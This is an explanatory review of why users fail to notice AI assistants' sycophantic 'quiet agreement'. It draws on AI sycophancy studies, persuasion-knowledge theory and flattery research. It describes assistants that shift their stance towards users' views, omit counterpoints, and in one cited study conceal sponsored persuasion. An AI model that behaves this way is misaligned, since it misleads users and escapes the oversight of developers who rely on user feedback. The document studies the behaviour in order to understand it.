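# Why users fail to notice quiet agreement from AI assistants

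## Flattery, quiet agreement and how people recognise influence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous quantities of text and that developers then train further to be helpful in conversation. These models tend to agree with, praise or validate users more than the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers learn about sycophancy partly from users' ratings and complaints, so it matters how much of it users can notice.

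*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) includes an illustrative exchange about driverless cars. The assistant opens by mentioning both their promise and their problems. The user says they are pretty risky, because the technology is complex and can fail or get hacked. The assistant's reply begins "You are absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective!" and calls the user's caution wise and prudent. It gives half a sentence to the possibility that driverless cars might reduce accidents.

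Another assistant might open with the same balanced overview but answer the same remark in the style of a technical manual. It replies that software has faults, sensors misread unusual situations, and attackers can reach a connected vehicle. It doesn't compliment the user or say "you're right", but it no longer mentions the benefits it listed a minute earlier. Sun and Wang instructed an assistant to behave this way. With a sceptical user, it had to "focus solely on limitations and potential risks", and it had to avoid praise and emotion throughout.

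Both assistants have moved towards the user's view, but only one also praises the user. The praising reply combines flattery, which is open praise of the user or of what the user said, with stance accommodation, in which the substance of the answer shifts towards the user's view because the user holds it. Stance accommodation without praise is quiet agreement, as in the flat reply. Sun and Wang make the same distinction between an assistant's demeanour (how it speaks) and its stance (what it says), and they call the shift "stance adaptation".

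People flattered and quietly agreed with each other long before chatbots existed. Psychologists count flattery and opinion conformity (voicing a person's own opinions back to them to be liked) as separate forms of ingratiation. According to *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, opinion conformity is the form researchers study most often in language models.

Flattery and quiet agreement can also be separated inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a false claim and when it did not, and took the average difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. They did the same for praise. When they pushed the model along the agreement direction, it agreed with more false claims, but its rate of praise barely changed. A developer who trains an assistant to stop giving compliments may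 therefore leave its quiet agreement unchanged.

### When agreement is a fault

An assistant should often agree with a user, for example when the user says that 18 minus 12 is 6. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gave some cue about what they believe or want, the response shifted towards that cue, and the shift reduced accuracy, scrutiny or completeness. Under this definition, warmth alone and genuine agreement are not sycophantic, but a response that builds on a bad premise or leaves out a correction can be, even if it contains no praise.

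Someone has to judge whether the last of those conditions is met. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does this by labelling each user claim as valid, refuted, contested and so on, then placing the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The scale puts omission on the agreeable side of neutral, so an assistant can lean towards the user by keeping quiet. The method works well for claims that someone can check, but it is harder to apply when informed people disagree, as they do about whether driverless cars are on balance too risky.

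Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the problem by treating sycophancy as "a counterfactual phenomenon". They ask whether the model would still agree if the user had leaned the other way, which can be tested without knowing the right answer. Agreement can then be defined as warranted if the assistant would have taken the same position with a user who rejected it. Suppose an enthusiast for driverless cars consults the flat-toned assistant. If it again dwells on software faults and hackers, it gave the sceptic its ordinary assessment. If it now talks only about fewer accidents, it was repeating the sceptic's own opinion.

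Bhalla and Gligorić turn this into a score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user leans yes) ÷ P(yes | user leans no) ]

A score of 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answers yes ten times as often to a user who leans yes. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or a bit over three times as often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times. One of the six models, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored slightly below zero on debate questions, which means its answers leaned slightly against the users' views.

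In this definition, "warranted" means that an answer does not depend on who is asking, so an assistant that gives everybody the same wrong answer passes. Users also give reasons for their opinions, and a good assistant should change its answer when those reasons are good. Bhalla and Gligorić account for this by keeping the factual content of the prompt fixed and changing only the stance the user expresses. *BASIL* warns that when studies count changed answers, some of the changes may be rational updates. The driverless-car user did give reasons, so the assistant could properly give hacking more weight, but nothing in the remark justified dropping the benefits.

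Training on human approval may be part of the cause, because developers reward the answers that people prefer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that people may favour agreeable answers, and if they do, models can learn to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human judgements, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

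### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Consumer research has a theory of how people notice influence. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier work on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. People grow up among advertisements and sales talk, and they develop persuasion knowledge from it, meaning beliefs about who tries to influence them, why, and by which tactics.

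In a recent summary, *The Washing Knowledge Model* by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems describes the two parties in the persuasion knowledge model, an agent who tries to persuade and a target who receives the attempt. When a car dealer (the agent) talks to a customer (the target), the customer draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about cars. Agent knowledge is about this dealer, including what the dealer stands to gain. Persuasion knowledge is about the tactics dealers use, such as a discount that ends tonight. The customer's response is called "coping", which doesn't have to mean resistance, since a customer who recognises the discount as a tactic may still want the car.

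Friestad and Wright's most important idea for understanding quiet agreement is what they call the change of meaning, in which an act that looked innocent takes on a different meaning once someone sees it as a tactic. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant's page on Yelp, the review site, that lacks a hygiene grade. A diner who has never thought about why a grade might be missing assumes it is a glitch. Once it occurs to the diner that restaurants have reason to hide bad grades, they see the missing grade as a warning.

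Asking people whether they intend to do something makes them more likely to do it, and hardly anyone recognises such a question as persuasion. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) describes an experiment in which naming the question's sponsor changed how students interpreted it. The researchers asked some students how likely they were to floss in the coming week, and a week later had all the students report how often they had flossed. Students who were never asked the question reported flossing 6.4 times, and those who were asked it reported 10.0. Another group, whose question came with a line naming a manufacturers' association for dental products as its sponsor, reported 1.75.

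The wording of the question was the same. In a separate pretest, readers had rated its intent to persuade at 2.4 out of 7 without a sponsor and 5.9 with the manufacturers' name on it. The backlash is probably not general, since in a parallel test on fatty food a self-interested sponsor only cancelled most of the question's effect. Still, the order of events fits the theory that a tactic influences people until they recognise it, because only then can they start to cope with it.

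Nielsen and colleagues point out that Friestad and Wright considered recognising the intent to persuade a necessary condition. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) want to extend the model beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, where the sales pitch is hidden inside an article or a video. People may react to such content because they are generally wary of the medium, without noticing the attempt to persuade them.

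AI assistants fit the model awkwardly because it is hard to say who the agent is and what their motive is. Unlike a dealer on commission, an assistant earns nothing by agreeing with a user about driverless cars, and the user may have no idea what its maker would gain either. But an assistant can influence people without selling them anything. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five language models in everyday conversations where users wanted information or advice, and looked for persuasive techniques that nobody had asked for. The models persuaded differently from people on Reddit, and the paper suggests this may help explain why users see them as impartial.

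Most people have met a flatterer and learned long ago to be wary of compliments from strangers. Probably very few have learned to see a dry paragraph about sensor faults that agrees with them as an attempt to win them over.

### From agreement to complaint

Relying on users to catch sycophancy works only if they notice the agreement, infer a motive behind it, discount the message, and then report it or give it a low rating. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

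Users can generally tell whether an answer supports them, but they cannot see the answer that someone with the opposite view would have got. Vennemeyer and colleagues observe that sycophantic and genuine agreement can look identical. Users who state an opinion in their first message also have no earlier, balanced answer to compare with the one they get. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also identifies "perspective sycophancy", in which a model adopts the user's ideological lens without openly endorsing it.

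Motive inference means concluding that someone's behaviour serves a hidden aim, such as making a sale. The equivalent with an assistant is recognition, which means concluding that it agrees because it tends to please. A user can notice the agreement and still put it down to having made a good point. Even commercial motives often escape people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted sponsored products. Detection peaked at 35.1% when the persuasion was explicit and fell to 9.5% when the researchers had told the model to conceal its intent. A tendency to agree should be harder to suspect than advertising, because everyone has heard of advertising.

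Users who suspect that an assistant wants to be liked may have the wrong suspicion, at least on factual questions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that backed a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user, but they followed apparently credible outside sources far more often. They also shifted towards the user's wrong answer about as much when only a private grader would see the response as when the user would. It is closer to the truth to suspect that the assistant gives too much weight to whatever users tell it, but people don't learn that suspicion from dealing with salespeople.

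People who recognise an attempt to influence them do not necessarily discount the message, or give it less weight. In influencer marketing, *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* distinguishes conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is recognising the intent, from evaluative persuasion knowledge, which is responding critically to it. In the commercial persuasion study, the large majority of participants who had chosen to keep a book still kept it after the researchers revealed what the chatbot had been doing. Some of them presumably liked the book, which weakens this evidence, but it does show that learning about the influence was not enough to undo most of the choices.

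Developers can observe only the reporting step, which can fail even when every earlier step has gone well. A user who notices the accommodation and corrects for it has little reason to tell anyone, and one who notices and enjoys it may click the thumbs-up. Negative feedback can also mislead, because a user may mark an answer down for its gushing tone without having a view on whether its content had shifted.

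### Two forms of the hypothesis

The claim that users miss quiet agreement can mean that they do not notice the assistant's stance changing (the strong form), or that they notice the assistant has come to agree with them but do not suspect why (the weak form).

Summaries tend to repeat the stronger, more striking form of the claim. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an article from the University of Florida, states that in Sun and Wang's experiment the chatbot's shifting opinions "became much less noticeable" without compliments. The paper's own check gives that limited support. Sun and Wang asked participants whether the assistant had seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs. On a seven-point scale, those whose assistant did adapt averaged 4.58, and those whose assistant stayed balanced averaged 4.01. Users therefore noticed some difference, but the gap is small. The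 second figure is also odd, since it suggests that the average user of a balanced assistant was unsure whether it had been adapting to them. Both averages combine praising and flat-toned assistants, so they don't show whether praise made the shift easier to notice.

Sun and Wang's theory points towards the weak form. People tend to take a single friendly signal, such as agreement, at face value, especially when they expected it. When praise is added, the combined signals may pass a threshold at which the behaviour starts to look strategic and people draw on their persuasion knowledge. On this account, flattery not only annoys people but also helps them notice that the assistant is accommodating them.

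The two forms call for different remedies. If users cannot see the shift, showing it to them should help, for example with a notice that the assistant has changed its position since the start of the conversation. If they see it and find it natural, which is the weak form, they learn nothing new from the notice, and some may take it as proof that the assistant was listening. The weak form also makes user surveys harder to interpret, because users who would truthfully say that the assistant agreed with them could also sincerely say that it was unbiased. Perceived objectivity, meaning how unbiased users say an assistant was, could then stay the same or even rise while the assistant's answers shifted further towards each user's views.

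## When shoppers suspect a salesperson

Consumer researchers have long studied a simpler case than the AI assistant, in which a salesperson compliments a customer. The customer may take the compliment as an honest opinion or as part of the sale. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that how the customer takes it depends on how easily a sales motive comes to mind and how much attention the customer can spare to think about it.

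Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describe experiments that varied how easily participants could see a salesperson's motive and how much else they had to attend to. In some versions the salesperson flattered the customer before the purchase, when a compliment could still help to close the sale. In others the flattery came afterward, when a motive is harder to see. Some participants judged the salesperson from the customer's position and others as observers. A customer has to listen, reply and decide what to buy at the same time, while an observer only has to watch.

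When a salesperson flattered customers before a purchase, both the customers and observers suspected an ulterior motive and thought the salesperson less sincere. When the flattery came afterwards, the customers were less likely to suspect a motive, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

Campbell and Kirmani use a two-stage theory of how people judge each other to explain why the customer is the more trusting one, even though the customer's money is at stake. In the first stage, which is quick and automatic, the customer concludes that a salesperson who said something kind is kind. The second stage takes effort, because the customer has to correct that impression by asking why the salesperson might have said it. Busy people often stop after the first stage, but they still notice an obvious motive because it takes so little effort to think of.

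The gap may have other causes. Customers enjoy compliments and may prefer to believe them, while observers may have reason to resent them. Chan and Sengupta (2013) argue in *Observing Flattery* that people who watch someone else receive a compliment compare themselves with that person. Their first reaction can be negative even if, on reflection, they think the compliment was sincere.

Campbell and Kirmani's other results fit an explanation based on attention better than one based on vanity or envy. When they reminded participants of persuasion motives beforehand, in a context unrelated to selling, busy customers became more suspicious. Reminding participants of persuasion tactics in general did not have the same effect, and getting them to think about unrelated ideas could keep even observers from suspecting anything. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* say a motive is more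 accessible when people expect it, associate it strongly with the situation, and have thought of it often and recently. All of these conditions tend to hold for persuasion motives at a used-car lot.

### Distrust after the sale

If shoppers suspect flattery because of its timing, a compliment should arouse little suspicion once the customer has paid. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested this on real shoppers. In *Christmas Clerks Beware*, Lorraine Chan (2006) describes how 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union. The clerk told some students before the purchase and others after it, "That's a great pair of sunglasses. I think they look good on you." The clerk only chatted with a third group. The buyers then reported whether and when the clerk had flattered them, and how trustworthy the clerk seemed.

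Students distrusted the clerk even when the compliment came too late to affect the sale. The researchers call this the sinister attribution error, which means suspecting a bad motive when the situation gives no reason to. The word "error" may be a little harsh, since a compliment after the sale can still discourage a return or bring the customer back.

Part of this work comes from Main's (2005) doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, which also includes a study where people only read about a sale. These readers, too, were more negative about flattery after the purchase than the situation warranted. The real shoppers distinguished even less between early and late flattery, and reacted simply to whether the clerk flattered them. In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative opinion before flattering the customer, which should have made the clerk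 seem honest, but customers were only slightly more positive.

This can be true even though Campbell and Kirmani found that late flattery was the kind busy customers let pass, because the two studies made different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers of the same flattery, while Main, Dahl and Darke compared flattered customers with unflattered ones. A customer complimented at the till can be less suspicious than a bystander but more suspicious than a customer whose clerk talked about the weather.

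The kiosk study questioned only people who had bought sunglasses. If early flattery drove some students away, the study lost the most suspicious members of that group and would understate the effect of timing. Asking buyers about flattery as well as trust may also have suggested the idea to them.

Shoppers may distrust flattery from a clerk more or less by reflex. Darke said in a 2007 Florida State University release that they are inclined to do so "before they even set foot in a store". Lorraine Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics. Sales experience seems to make people more discriminating. According to Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives*, ordinary consumers react defensively regardless of the signs of an ulterior motive, while those who also think of themselves as sales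 agents are better at telling the cases apart.

A reflex like this takes almost no spare attention, but it needs a familiar trigger, such as a compliment from a salesperson.

### A question that nobody suspects

Williams and colleagues found that asking students about flossing made them floss more. A question like this has none of the familiar signs of persuasion that people react to. The effect can be large. In a 1980 study that Williams and colleagues describe, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people whether they would be willing to give three hours to the American Cancer Society. Later, 31% of them agreed to do it, compared with 4% of people who had not been asked beforehand.

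Naming the makers of dental products as the question's sponsor turned students against flossing, but naming the American Dental Association to another group in the same experiment did not. Readers in the pretest rated the association version's intent to persuade at 3.2 out of 7, only slightly above the question alone. Students who answered that version still flossed 8.3 times in the week, more than those who never got the question. The association obviously cares about flossing, but it doesn't seem to make money from it.

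In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues had some students count their own blinks while they read and answered the question, to use up their attention. The others counted blinks beforehand. Among students with full attention, those who saw the manufacturers' name flossed 1.9 times in the week, against 2.7 for those who never got the question. That difference was too small to be reliable, so the strong backlash in the first experiment may have been partly due to chance. But students who saw the manufacturers' name while counting blinks flossed 4.9 times.

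People may misreport how often they floss, so the third experiment used a choice the researchers could watch. They asked 191 students how likely they were to eat fatty foods in the coming week or, for comparison, to watch television. Some of the food questions carried the name of an organic growers' association. Ten minutes later, in another room, the students picked a snack for what they thought was a taste test, while an assistant secretly noted whether each student took chocolate chip cookies or rice cakes.

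| Question the students answered | Chose cookies, full attention | Chose cookies, counting blinks |
|---|---|---|
| About television | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| About fatty foods, no sponsor | 37.0% | 44.1% |
| About fatty foods, organic growers as sponsor | 78.3% | 39.5% |

The question about fatty foods roughly halved the number of people who ate cookies. Naming the growers almost eliminated this effect, but only among students who had enough attention free to think about it.

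The students who were busy counting blinks had apparently noticed the growers' name. In a pretest, 79% of the blink counters could pick it out of a list, compared with 86% of the others. The pretest had only 28 people and could have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that the busy students read the name and drew no conclusion from it. The undistracted students did seem to draw one. In a word-sorting task after the snack, those who had seen the growers' name reacted to "suspicious", "manipulate" and "coerce" in 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 seconds for undistracted students who had seen no sponsor.

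This is better evidence about attention than Campbell and Kirmani's comparison of customers with observers, because here everyone had the same role and was the target of the same question.

The last experiment had no sponsor. Students read a research abstract and then a description of Teach for America, a charity that places graduates in schools as teachers. Among students who were not asked about their intentions, 11.4% left an address to receive more information. Among those who were asked after reading an abstract on an unrelated subject, 34.2% left an address. A third group was asked the same question after reading an abstract explaining that questions about intentions change behaviour, and only 13.2% of them left an address.

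Students who had read the explanation also rated the question's intent to persuade higher, at 5.2 out of 7, against 1.8 among students who had read the unrelated abstract. Teaching people about a hidden influence can therefore remove nearly all of it, at least under favorable conditions. The groups were small (5 of 38 students left an address after the explanation, 12 of 35 without it), and the lesson described the exact influence the students encountered a few minutes later. The evidence would be stronger if the lesson had worked a month later on a question they weren't expecting.

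### Noticing an advertisement and understanding it

Researchers have run enough studies of persuasion knowledge to pool the results in meta-analyses. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) covers the field as a whole. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is narrower and closer to quiet influence. It pools 61 papers, with 57 separate sets of data, on advertising that looks like ordinary content, such as a blog post or a product in a film. The experiments added a label, such as the tag "#spon" on a post, and measured what changed.

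On average, as the theory predicts, the labels made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. The effects varied with the label's wording and timing, people's awareness of it, the product and the sample, so a regulator could not sum up what a label achieves in a single figure.

Eisend and colleagues also distinguished recognizing an advertisement from understanding that it is meant to change one's mind, which earlier studies often treated as the same thing. In their statistical model of how the responses depend on each other, people who recognized the advertising remembered the brand better but did not think worse of it. People's opinion of the brand changed when they understood the intent. The model relies partly on correlations between people's answers, so it cannot establish causation, but it is consistent with Campbell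 and Kirmani's finding that reminders of motives aroused suspicion while reminders of tactics did not. It also fits the weak form of the hypothesis about AI assistants, that users notice the agreement but do not suspect the reason for it.

*Beyond Skepticism* shows in four studies that persuasion knowledge can also make a message more credible, rather than only making people more sceptical. Someone who thinks hard about how others try to persuade them may decide that a particular attempt is respectable.

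### Seeing through flattery and liking it anyway

People who suspect a motive may still be swayed by flattery. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with a department store leaflet that praised the reader's fashion sense. The store had never met its readers and obviously wanted to sell them clothes. According to Scientific American, the hypothesis was that such flattery works even on people who recognise it as flattery.

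According to HKUST (2010), Chan and Sengupta gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and gave others no time limit. Those who had to hurry were far more positive, even about the store's sincerity. Chan and Sengupta distinguish an explicit attitude, which people reach by thinking and can correct, from an implicit one, which forms automatically and outside their awareness. They argue that flattery creates a favorable implicit attitude, and that thinking about the motive adds a less favorable explicit attitude without removing the implicit one. A five-second limit is a rough way to measure something outside awareness, because people who answer fast may not have finished thinking. But both explanations support Campbell and Kirmani's idea that suspicion develops late and takes effort.

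In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. People seem to have kept the warm feeling but forgotten their reasons for discounting it.

Reading that the store had high prices and a narrow range lowered participants' considered opinion of it but not their implicit attitude. The implicit attitude was less favorable, however, in people who had written about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet. Chan and Sengupta take this to mean that flattery works by satisfying a wish to feel good about oneself, so it has less effect on people who already feel good about themselves.

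This research has led to conflicting advice for shops and marketers. The headline of Lorraine Chan's article on the sunglasses study tells shop clerks that flattery won't work, while the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* advises marketers to use compliments. Both could be right. The sunglasses buyers reported how much they trusted the clerk soon after the sale, when their suspicions were still on their minds. Chan and Sengupta also studied quick reactions and choices made some days later, and suspicion affected these less, so a customer can tell a researcher that they distrust a flattering clerk and still go back to the shop.

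### Checking the cues against a quiet chatbot

In these experiments, four things helped shoppers suspect a salesperson: a visible motive, a familiar tactic, a moment when the tactic would benefit the salesperson, and enough spare attention to connect these. Very little of this is present when a chatbot agrees with users without praising them.

A visible motive is the best-supported cue for suspicion, since the same question had opposite effects on flossing depending on whether its sponsor was the dental association or the manufacturers, who stood to profit. An AI assistant looks more like the dental association. Users may know that the company that makes it wants them to keep their subscriptions, but that motive applies to the whole product and is hard to connect with any single answer.

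Flattery and quiet agreement differ most in how familiar people are with them. The sunglasses buyers distrusted compliments that came too late to affect the sale, which suggests that a well-known tactic can arouse distrust even without a visible motive. If people react the same way to machines, they should also distrust a gushing chatbot, even though it earns no commission. Quiet agreement is not a well-known tactic, but the flattery experiments all used open compliments, so they do not show how shoppers would react to a clerk who simply came round to their opinion.

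Timing is an even weaker clue. Shoppers know when a sale is still open, and a compliment at that moment tends to make them suspicious. A conversation with an assistant usually has no such moment. The assistant agrees right after the user states an opinion, which is also when an honest reply would come.

Nobody is waiting for a chatbot user to decide, as a salesperson waits for a shopper, so users can stop and read an answer twice. But they are still customers rather than observers, occupied with their own problem and what to type next. Most of these conversations are also private, so there is no bystander who might become suspicious. Attention alone may not help much. In the snack experiment, students with full attention followed the unsponsored question just as readily as those who were counting blinks, because nothing in it gave them a reason to be suspicious.

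The comparison with shops has limits, because a salesperson really does want to make a sale, and a shopper who suspects this is right. A user who looks for a sales pitch behind an assistant's agreement may find none and feel reassured. The closest precedent is the Teach for America experiment, where students learned about an effect rather than a seller. This was enough, which is encouraging, although those students did come to see the question as an attempt to persuade them.

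These influences also differ in direction from an assistant's agreement. The flattering leaflet, the clerk's compliments and the question about flossing all steered people towards something they might not otherwise have bought or done. Shoppers who end up buying a second jacket can at least wonder how that happened. An assistant that agrees with its users leaves them with the opinion they already had, perhaps held a little more firmly, so they have no unexpected purchase to wonder about.

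## Agreeing with the boss compared with praising the boss

Subordinates often adopt their bosses' opinions, and psychologists have studied this alongside praise since the 1960s. If quiet agreement is harder to notice than flattery, bosses should recognize insincere praise more often than insincere agreement.

The social psychologist Edward Jones laid out the subject in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Hamilton (1983), in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, quotes Jones's definition of ingratiation as behaviour "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about the attractiveness of one's personal qualities. The main tactics are flattery, opinion conformity and self-presentation, which includes advertising one's strengths. The word "illicitly" makes motive part of the definition. If two managers endorse the same plan in the same words, but only one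 does it to win a promotion, only that one is ingratiating. To tell them apart, the boss has to work out why each agreed.

Ingratiators therefore face a dilemma, because someone who depends heavily on one boss has the most to gain from pleasing that boss, but the dependence also gives the boss good reason to be suspicious. Jones wrote that a transparent flatterer "loses ground and suffers from the attempt", because the target may respond with mistrust or hostility.

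Hamilton adopts Jones's ranking of tactics for dealing with someone more powerful, which puts opinion conformity first, self-promotion second and flattery last. Flattery is risky because a compliment on the boss's performance can imply that the subordinate had expected worse. Conformity is easier to hide. A careful conformist occasionally disagrees, mildly, on matters the boss cares little about, so that the boss can't tell what the conformist really thinks.

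Ingratiators can also mislead without lying. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) cite Jones and colleagues' observation that flattery and conformity often convey "the truth but not the whole truth". One manager they interviewed had praised a chief executive for leading a company through a rough patch, but didn't mention that improving industry conditions might have been the main reason for the recovery. The flat-toned assistant that stopped listing the benefits of driverless cars also misled by omission.

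### Both tactics make people likeable

Praise and agreement win favour in slightly different ways. According to Park and colleagues, people find it hard to dislike someone who seems to think highly of them, and they feel some obligation to return a compliment with support. Agreement works mainly because people tend to like those who share their attitudes. But it is also an indirect form of flattery, since agreeing with an opinion endorses the judgement behind it.

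In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, a meta-analysis of 69 studies, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the person. According to Park and colleagues' summary of the results, flattery and opinion conformity tended to make people liked, but self-promotion did not.

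The effects in Gordon's analysis also varied with how transparent the ingratiation seemed, as Jones expected, and with whether it was aimed up or down the hierarchy and whether the person judging it was the target or an observer. The effect of transparency doesn't show that people see through conformity less often than praise. Even if conformity won more liking than flattery, people might recognise both equally well but enjoy agreement more.

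### Subtle ingratiation in the boardroom

It is hard to ingratiate oneself with company directors, because they deal with ambitious people every day and know what those people want from them. Stern and Westphal (2010), in *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, studied how executives win seats on the boards of other companies, often with the help of a colleague's recommendation. They used psychological theory and interviews with 42 directors to list tactics that a target should be less likely to see as manipulative. An article from Stern's business school (Mays, 2010) gives the list with examples.

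| Subtle form | What it disguises |
|---|---|
| Asking for advice, such as how the person closed a deal so successfully | Praise |
| Praising the person to their friends, in the hope that word gets back | Praise |
| Saying that a compliment may embarrass the person, then giving it | Praise |
| Arguing before giving in | Agreement |
| Learning the person's opinion from someone else, then voicing it to them | Agreement |
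| Expressing a value the person holds before praising or agreeing | Either |
| Mentioning a shared affiliation, such as a religion or party, before praising or agreeing | Either |

The table shows that subtlety and agreement are separate matters. An executive can disguise a compliment as a question, and a yes-man who immediately endorses every remark is not subtle. In Mays's example of arguing before agreeing, the subordinate tells the manager, "At first, I didn't see your point but it makes total sense now." An assistant that opens with a balanced overview and then agrees once the user objects produces much the same sequence, whether or not its training aimed at that effect.

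Stern and Westphal then surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. strategy+business' *The Role of Flattery in Boardroom Appointments* reports a sample of 134 chief executives and 765 directors. Ingratiation was more likely to lead to a board seat when more of it took the subtle forms. According to the magazine, an executive who twice in a year complimented a director on the nominating committee in the form of a request for advice, and twice agreed enthusiastically with that director, became 68% more likely to get a seat. That figure combines praise with agreement, so we can't tell which had more effect.

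Executives who came from the upper class or had a background in politics, law or sales used the subtle forms more often and more successfully. Stern attributes this to practice, since flattery and agreement are an accepted part of life in those settings.

It is unclear whether the subtle forms of ingratiation worked because they hid the motive. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) states that flattery wins board seats "only if" the target does not recognise it as an attempt to gain a favour. The study's own abstract is more careful, presenting the idea that subtle forms arouse less cynicism as something "our theory suggests". The survey data showed that subtle ingratiators were more likely to get a colleague's recommendation, which helped them to the seat. But a director might recommend someone without suspecting anything, or might see what the person was doing and appreciate how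 gracefully they did it.

The subtle forms may also be more pleasant. A request for advice invites a director to talk about a success. A colleague who argues and then gives in lets the director win an argument, which most people enjoy more than instant agreement. The resistance may well lower suspicion too, because it makes the colleague seem independent, but a count of board seats can't separate the two effects. The word "only" is also too strong, because Park and colleagues report that in Stern and Westphal's data more ingratiation helped even at average levels of sophistication, and helped more when it was subtle.

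How much people like someone is a poor measure of whether they suspect that person of insincerity. The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, describes a later study by Westphal, *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, in which executives came to like and admire high-status colleagues more just before meeting them. The colleagues rated these executives as very likeable, and the newspaper takes this to mean that the colleagues never felt the conversations were insincere. But the department store's leaflet won customers over even though the store's motive was plain, so a high rating doesn't show that the colleagues suspected nothing. The executives may also have meant what they said by the time they said it, which would have left less insincerity to detect.

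### What chief executives heard and believed

Park and colleagues studied how ingratiation affects the person who receives it. In 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of large American companies, along with directors and senior managers who dealt with them, and analysed answers from 451 chief executives and 3,135 directors and managers. The directors and managers reported how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue. They also reported how often they had told the executive they shared an opinion when they did not entirely share it.

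The average colleague admitted to 3.64 exaggerated compliments and 3.31 overstated agreements a year. The researchers identified about thirteen colleagues for each chief executive who replied, so if the colleagues who didn't answer behaved like those who did, a typical chief executive received nearly one of each every week.

The researchers asked chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership against those of their peers, and asked their colleagues to rate them too. They measured overconfidence as the gap between the two ratings. Executives who received more flattery and conformity had a larger gap, though the correlation was modest at 0.24. The link held when the researchers accounted for narcissism and, among the 313 executives with earlier data, for their earlier overconfidence.

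When their companies did badly, the overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy. The companies then tended to keep doing badly, and boards dismissed more of these executives. At a poorly performing company, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery and conformity eventually raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%. A survey over time can't establish causes as an experiment can, but the order of events fits the researchers' explanation.

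Executives who received a lot of ingratiation reported getting about as much negative information on performance, competitors and the industry as other executives did, so the harm doesn't seem to have come from colleagues withholding bad news. Instead, these executives apparently drew more comfortable conclusions from the information. Park and colleagues suggest that overconfident leaders blame poor results on the economy, or on subordinates for carrying out the strategy badly.

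Chief executives also noticed much of what their colleagues were doing. Park et al. compared the colleagues' answers with the chief executives' own reports of how often particular people had behaved in these ways. The match averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The counts agreed closely even though the executives were counting compliments and their colleagues were counting only compliments they knew to be exaggerated. This resembles the weak form of the hypothesis about AI assistants, in which people see the agreement but don't suspect the reason for it. It isn't proof, because the researchers inferred from earlier work that the executives took such remarks as sincere.

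The study doesn't show whether praise or agreement did more to inflate the executives' confidence. Answers about the two were so closely correlated that the researchers treated them as a single quantity. They had expected the correlation because they thought the two tactics worked in closely related ways. It may also arise because people who want something from a chief executive use any tactic available.

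### Why the target believes it

Park and colleagues' explanation depends on an old finding that people readily recognise ingratiation aimed at someone else but are less cynical about ingratiation aimed at them. Hamilton traces this finding to a 1967 experiment by Jones and three colleagues, in which bystanders were more sensitive to insincerity than the targets were. People observing a salesperson were also more suspicious than the customers were, which Campbell and Kirmani attributed to the customers' lack of spare attention.

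The psychologist Roos Vonk's 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, puts more weight on self-esteem. A compliment makes its target feel good, which gives them a reason to believe the speaker meant it. Bystanders get no such benefit, so they find it easier to question the speaker's sincerity.

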